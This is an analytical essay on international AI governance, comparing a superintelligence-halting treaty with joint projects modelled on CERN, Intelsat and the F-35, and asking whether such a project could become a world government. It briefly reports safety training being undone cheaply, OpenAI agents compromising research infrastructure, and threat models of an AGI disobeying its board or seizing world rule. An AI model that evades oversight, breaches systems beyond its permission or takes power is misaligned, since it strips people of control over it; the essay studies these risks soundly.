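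Open-weight models are a different problem, because no treaty can recall them. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. The draft would let people keep these models but limit further training. This might stop someone from turning an old model into a much more capable one, but it would not keep the old model's safeguards in place. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. No compute limit would catch training on such a small scale. The draft is meant to prevent superintelligence and would do little about hackers who use the models already available.

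Gomes argues that restrictions can make AI harder to supervise, because people who lose legal access may turn to smuggled chips or foreign providers. Poorer countries that cannot train their own models would also become more dependent on those that can. Gomes would let open weights circulate but build checks into the chips that run them, and a body similar to the IAEA would oversee those checks. The draft partly addresses these problems by letting members keep existing models and buy monitored chips. A long halt could still preserve the current inequality, because American companies would keep the best closed models while other countries could not legally train rivals.

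### Secrets and a council of two

Developers and armies have good reason to fear the inspections. A company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show inspectors its code and data, including any trade secrets. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, and the technical body would log who had looked at the data. But that body would have to share what it learned with the United States and China, so a French company's methods might reach its main competitors in both countries. Scher and colleagues accept that some secrets might leak and consider this better than a race to superintelligence.

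Technology could reduce the problem but not remove it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Both sides could later verify how the chips had been used, without having to trust each other's processors. Scher suggests that software could review a laboratory's code and report only possible violations to inspectors. Neither method would help with an undeclared data centre.

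Countries outside the Council would have little say in the treaty. They could propose amendments and attend a conference every three years, but the United States and China could change the text by themselves, and the change would bind everyone. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that these two countries lead in AI, that a small council can act quickly, and that other powerful states could negotiate for seats. These are good reasons to give the two countries special influence, but they don't give the rest much reason to accept rules they cannot vote on. A country without a seat might still join because it feared superintelligence, wanted chips or expected sanctions if it refused.

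For such a country, the treaty would look much like a world government in one field. Others would write the law, inspectors would check compliance, and foreign forces might attack if the country disobeyed, even if it had never joined. For the United States and China, it would be much closer to an ordinary treaty, because nothing could change without their consent. The Council would also have no army of its own. The arrangement is therefore better described as joint rule by two great powers over one technology. This avoids creating a single world ruler but leaves nobody above the two to settle their disputes.

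Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They respond that superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history, which would be a much greater danger to freedom. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and its owners can control it.

The monitoring might also have to expand as technology improved. If researchers kept reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train one. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all of these computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason they want to stop the research first.

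## Could a joint international AI project become a world government?

Governments could build the most advanced AI together instead of halting it. A joint project would give its members less reason to race one another, and one with a clear lead could slow down without being overtaken when a model looked dangerous. But if its AI became powerful enough, the project might end up ruling the countries outside it, and perhaps its own founders.

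### Three ways to share a technology

European states founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, after particle accelerators became too expensive for many of them to build alone. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member one vote and requires it to pay according to its national income. In practice the members aim for near-unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The convention also bars the laboratory from doing military work, bars its staff from taking instructions from governments, and requires it to make its results generally available.

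An AI laboratory could hardly publish everything, because the weights of a dangerous model are far more useful to an attacker than particle data. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) therefore propose different rules. Their laboratory would start with EU countries and partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, and only full members could use the most sensitive models. It would need €30–35 billion over three years. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, so the laboratory would be more likely to give Europe a trusted supplier than to overtake everyone else.

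Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global satellite communications network, gave its members unequal votes. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, treats the consortium as a promising precedent because satellites had both commercial and strategic value. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a shared system would look better to poorer countries.

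The first members signed interim terms in 1964. Votes depended on international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes beyond the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some Europeans had to agree. On budgets, launches and a few other matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely.

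The Europeans also won a promise to renegotiate. The definitive terms of 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself. Everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so Washington had agreed to have less influence later in return for speed and control at the start.

Belfield, who also proposed the chip agreement, thinks frontier AI has too many military uses to be developed as openly as CERN's research, and prefers the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The US leads that programme, and allies who pay more get more of the technology sooner. Belfield's AI partnership would include the US government, its allies and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. The US government would probably consult the allies but make the decisions itself. An unhappy ally could withdraw its money, researchers or chip-making equipment,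 although Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might not dare to because they depend on American military protection.

| Model | Who owns the system | Who votes | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | The organisation itself | Member states, one vote each | Everyone, through open research |
| CERN for AI | A public body under EU law | Member states, with votes partly weighted by investment | Full members most, with limited access for partial members |
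| Intelsat (1964) | The members, through their investments | Members, weighted by telephone traffic | Members, through satellite service, profits and technical data |
| Belfield's partnership | Governments and companies together | Probably no formal votes; the United States decides | The United States first, then its allies and companies |

### From a laboratory to a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might let its owner overpower a state. The paper uses AGI to mean AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, and do it more cheaply. Intelsat never ruled anyone because controlling a telephone network does not give its owner that power. Forethought published the argument as work in progress and holds its recommendations weakly.

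The developers of the first AGI would have to decide what it obeys, and would probably train it to follow a written constitution. Somebody would still have to settle unclear cases and amend the text, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If the training worked, the board would control the AGI and any later systems that the AGI helped to build.

The AGI would then do AI research. Each better system could speed up work on the next. If this "intelligence explosion" were large enough, AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence. Forethought suggests that the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and keep anyone else from building superintelligence.

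By that point the project would have the power of a world government, or what Bostrom calls a singleton, even though nobody had set one up. The board could give the power back, for example by publishing the weights, but nobody could force it to. The board might also use the project's lead only to stop rival projects, which would leave it with supreme power in one field and states in charge of the rest.

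The argument assumes that the AI obeys. It also depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much of it one project can achieve without outside help. Suppose a rival is four months behind when the leader's AI begins to make research ten times faster. While the rival spends four months reaching the same point, the leader makes 40 months of ordinary progress. If research only doubles in speed, the leader makes eight months of progress. The lead would also matter much less if the acceleration stopped after a few weeks or the rival stole the leader's model.

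### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort per workday of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research output. People still set the priorities, and agents did very little high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

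The agents have improved since then, though unevenly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve finished models.

This unevenness matters because the work AI doesn't speed up limits how fast research can go overall. If AI did half of all research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work. Experiments also need chips, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits.

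Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its progress. In October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It attributed the unusually high score of one Gemini 4 model to more computing power and investment. But on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process ran on its own.

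Both accounts could be true if AI sustained progress that would otherwise have slowed, or if the largest gains came after the October report. But the number of releases is weak evidence of capability, since a company can sell several versions of one system. The October report relied on better evidence of the pace of progress, an index of capability that had been rising steadily.

These reports suggest that research has probably accelerated, but they do not show that it is close to ten times faster or that such a pace would last. The leaders also have close rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that in April 2026 DeepSeek estimated its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. The gap may be larger, because American companies are testing models they have not released. Still, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems far ahead of the other, since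 each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography at about the same time.

It is also doubtful that the AI would obey. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. If a board could not control its AI, a powerful project might produce a government run by machines. Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, predicts that a self-improving AGI would probably set up a world government for its own reasons, and that people would have to persuade it to leave them some freedom. Straus also thinks AGI is inevitable if possible, which overlooks the option of not building it.

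### A charter for a project that might rule

Forethought thinks a large intelligence explosion is likely enough that governments should design any joint project as if it might come to rule the world. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed "Intelsat for AGI". The project's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's permission to train any other model above 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 100 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

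The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Countries in good standing would share 10%. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%, but companies could not vote. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what the AI must obey and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders.

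This check is weaker in Forethought's draft treaty, which keeps the two-thirds vote but leaves out the separate consent of the founders. The draft also does not specify whether non-voting shares count towards the total. If they don't count, and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. Better drafting could fix both problems, though the United States might object.

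Forethought adds physical checks in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require six founders to agree. But the chips must decrypt a model to run it, so the chips would have to protect the weights even from a government whose soldiers controlled the building.

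Forethought illustrates the case for including several governments with a simple calculation. If a democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and four such leaders all have to agree, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that their ambitions are independent. If a war or some other crisis had a 5% chance of making all four authoritarian at once, the risk would be at least 5%. Where the United States can decide alone, the calculated risk remains 20%.

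Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by the whole world, partly because the US government would probably refuse a global one. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Each country's share of the votes would stay fixed because, after AGI, a country might rapidly create digital citizens to outvote the others. But fixed shares could become very unfair if populations changed for ordinary reasons.

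The charter would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat suggests that such a promise can work, but the United States kept its promise there while its technological lead was shrinking. In an intelligence explosion its lead would grow, and five years might be long enough for the project to become unstoppable. Forethought concedes that the United States might be less willing to make the same trade if its power were growing.

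### The countries left outside

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of humanity. Forethought calls the arrangement unjust to most of the world but thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people adds far more moral diversity than going from 100 million to eight billion. Even if this is true, people outside the founding countries do not consent to a government just because some of the people it represents share their values.

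Countries outside the project that gave up large training runs would get some of its profits, access to its released models and a promise that it would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. If every country qualified, India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the shares. The sovereignty promise would matter most if the project gained overwhelming power, but then nobody could punish the project for breaking it.

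Forethought's plan would let China join but not as a founder, and it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. China might still refuse, as the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, because the United States would keep its lead. Forethought acknowledges that excluded powers might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the data centres.

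Belfield thinks a joint project would frighten rivals less than an American one, because a president could not easily secretly persuade allies to support a surprise attack. The project could also show rivals some of its risk assessments. These are good reasons to expect less fear of a sudden strike, but a rival might fear gradual domination just as much.

If a single project's safety methods were wrong, nobody else would have a comparable system to help contain the damage. Lerner makes a similar argument for keeping backups. Spies could also concentrate on one target. Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who worked on the American atomic bomb, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

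One benefit of a monopoly is that it could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing a race. It would also have to decide what to do with the idle chips. When OpenAI restricted work on one group of models in August, it moved computing power to others, which offset about 85% of the reduction. Forethought's project would first speed up AI development, with training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts this in exchange for a lead large enough to allow a pause.

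### A company or a single state in the same position

Forethought considers a private company the least likely of the three to become a world government, because its own government has an army, can monitor the company and can take it over. If a company did become a world government, its AI would answer to a chief executive or a few large shareholders. Forethought expects the company's government to step in before that happens, probably in haste and without its allies.

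A project run by one government would answer to no higher authority at home, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until it shared the model. A coalition that already included the main equipment suppliers would be less exposed to such pressure. A joint project would therefore be harder for the rest of the world to stop, although it would be safer from one ambitious president.

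Belfield compares the same three options on seven qualities and ranks the allied partnership first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility. A national project ranks first for security, but below even a private company for keeping the peace, avoiding a race and resisting misuse. These rankings are Belfield's judgments, and they conflict with Forethought's preference for a government-led project over a private one, largely because Forethought is asking who should control an AI that might rule everyone.

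If progress stays gradual and several developers remain close in capability, well-regulated companies look safer than any central project, because courts, governments and competitors can still restrain them. Shared control becomes more valuable if one project is about to pull far ahead. Intelsat took two years to set up even though the United States was eager, so governments might have to choose before they know which situation they are in.
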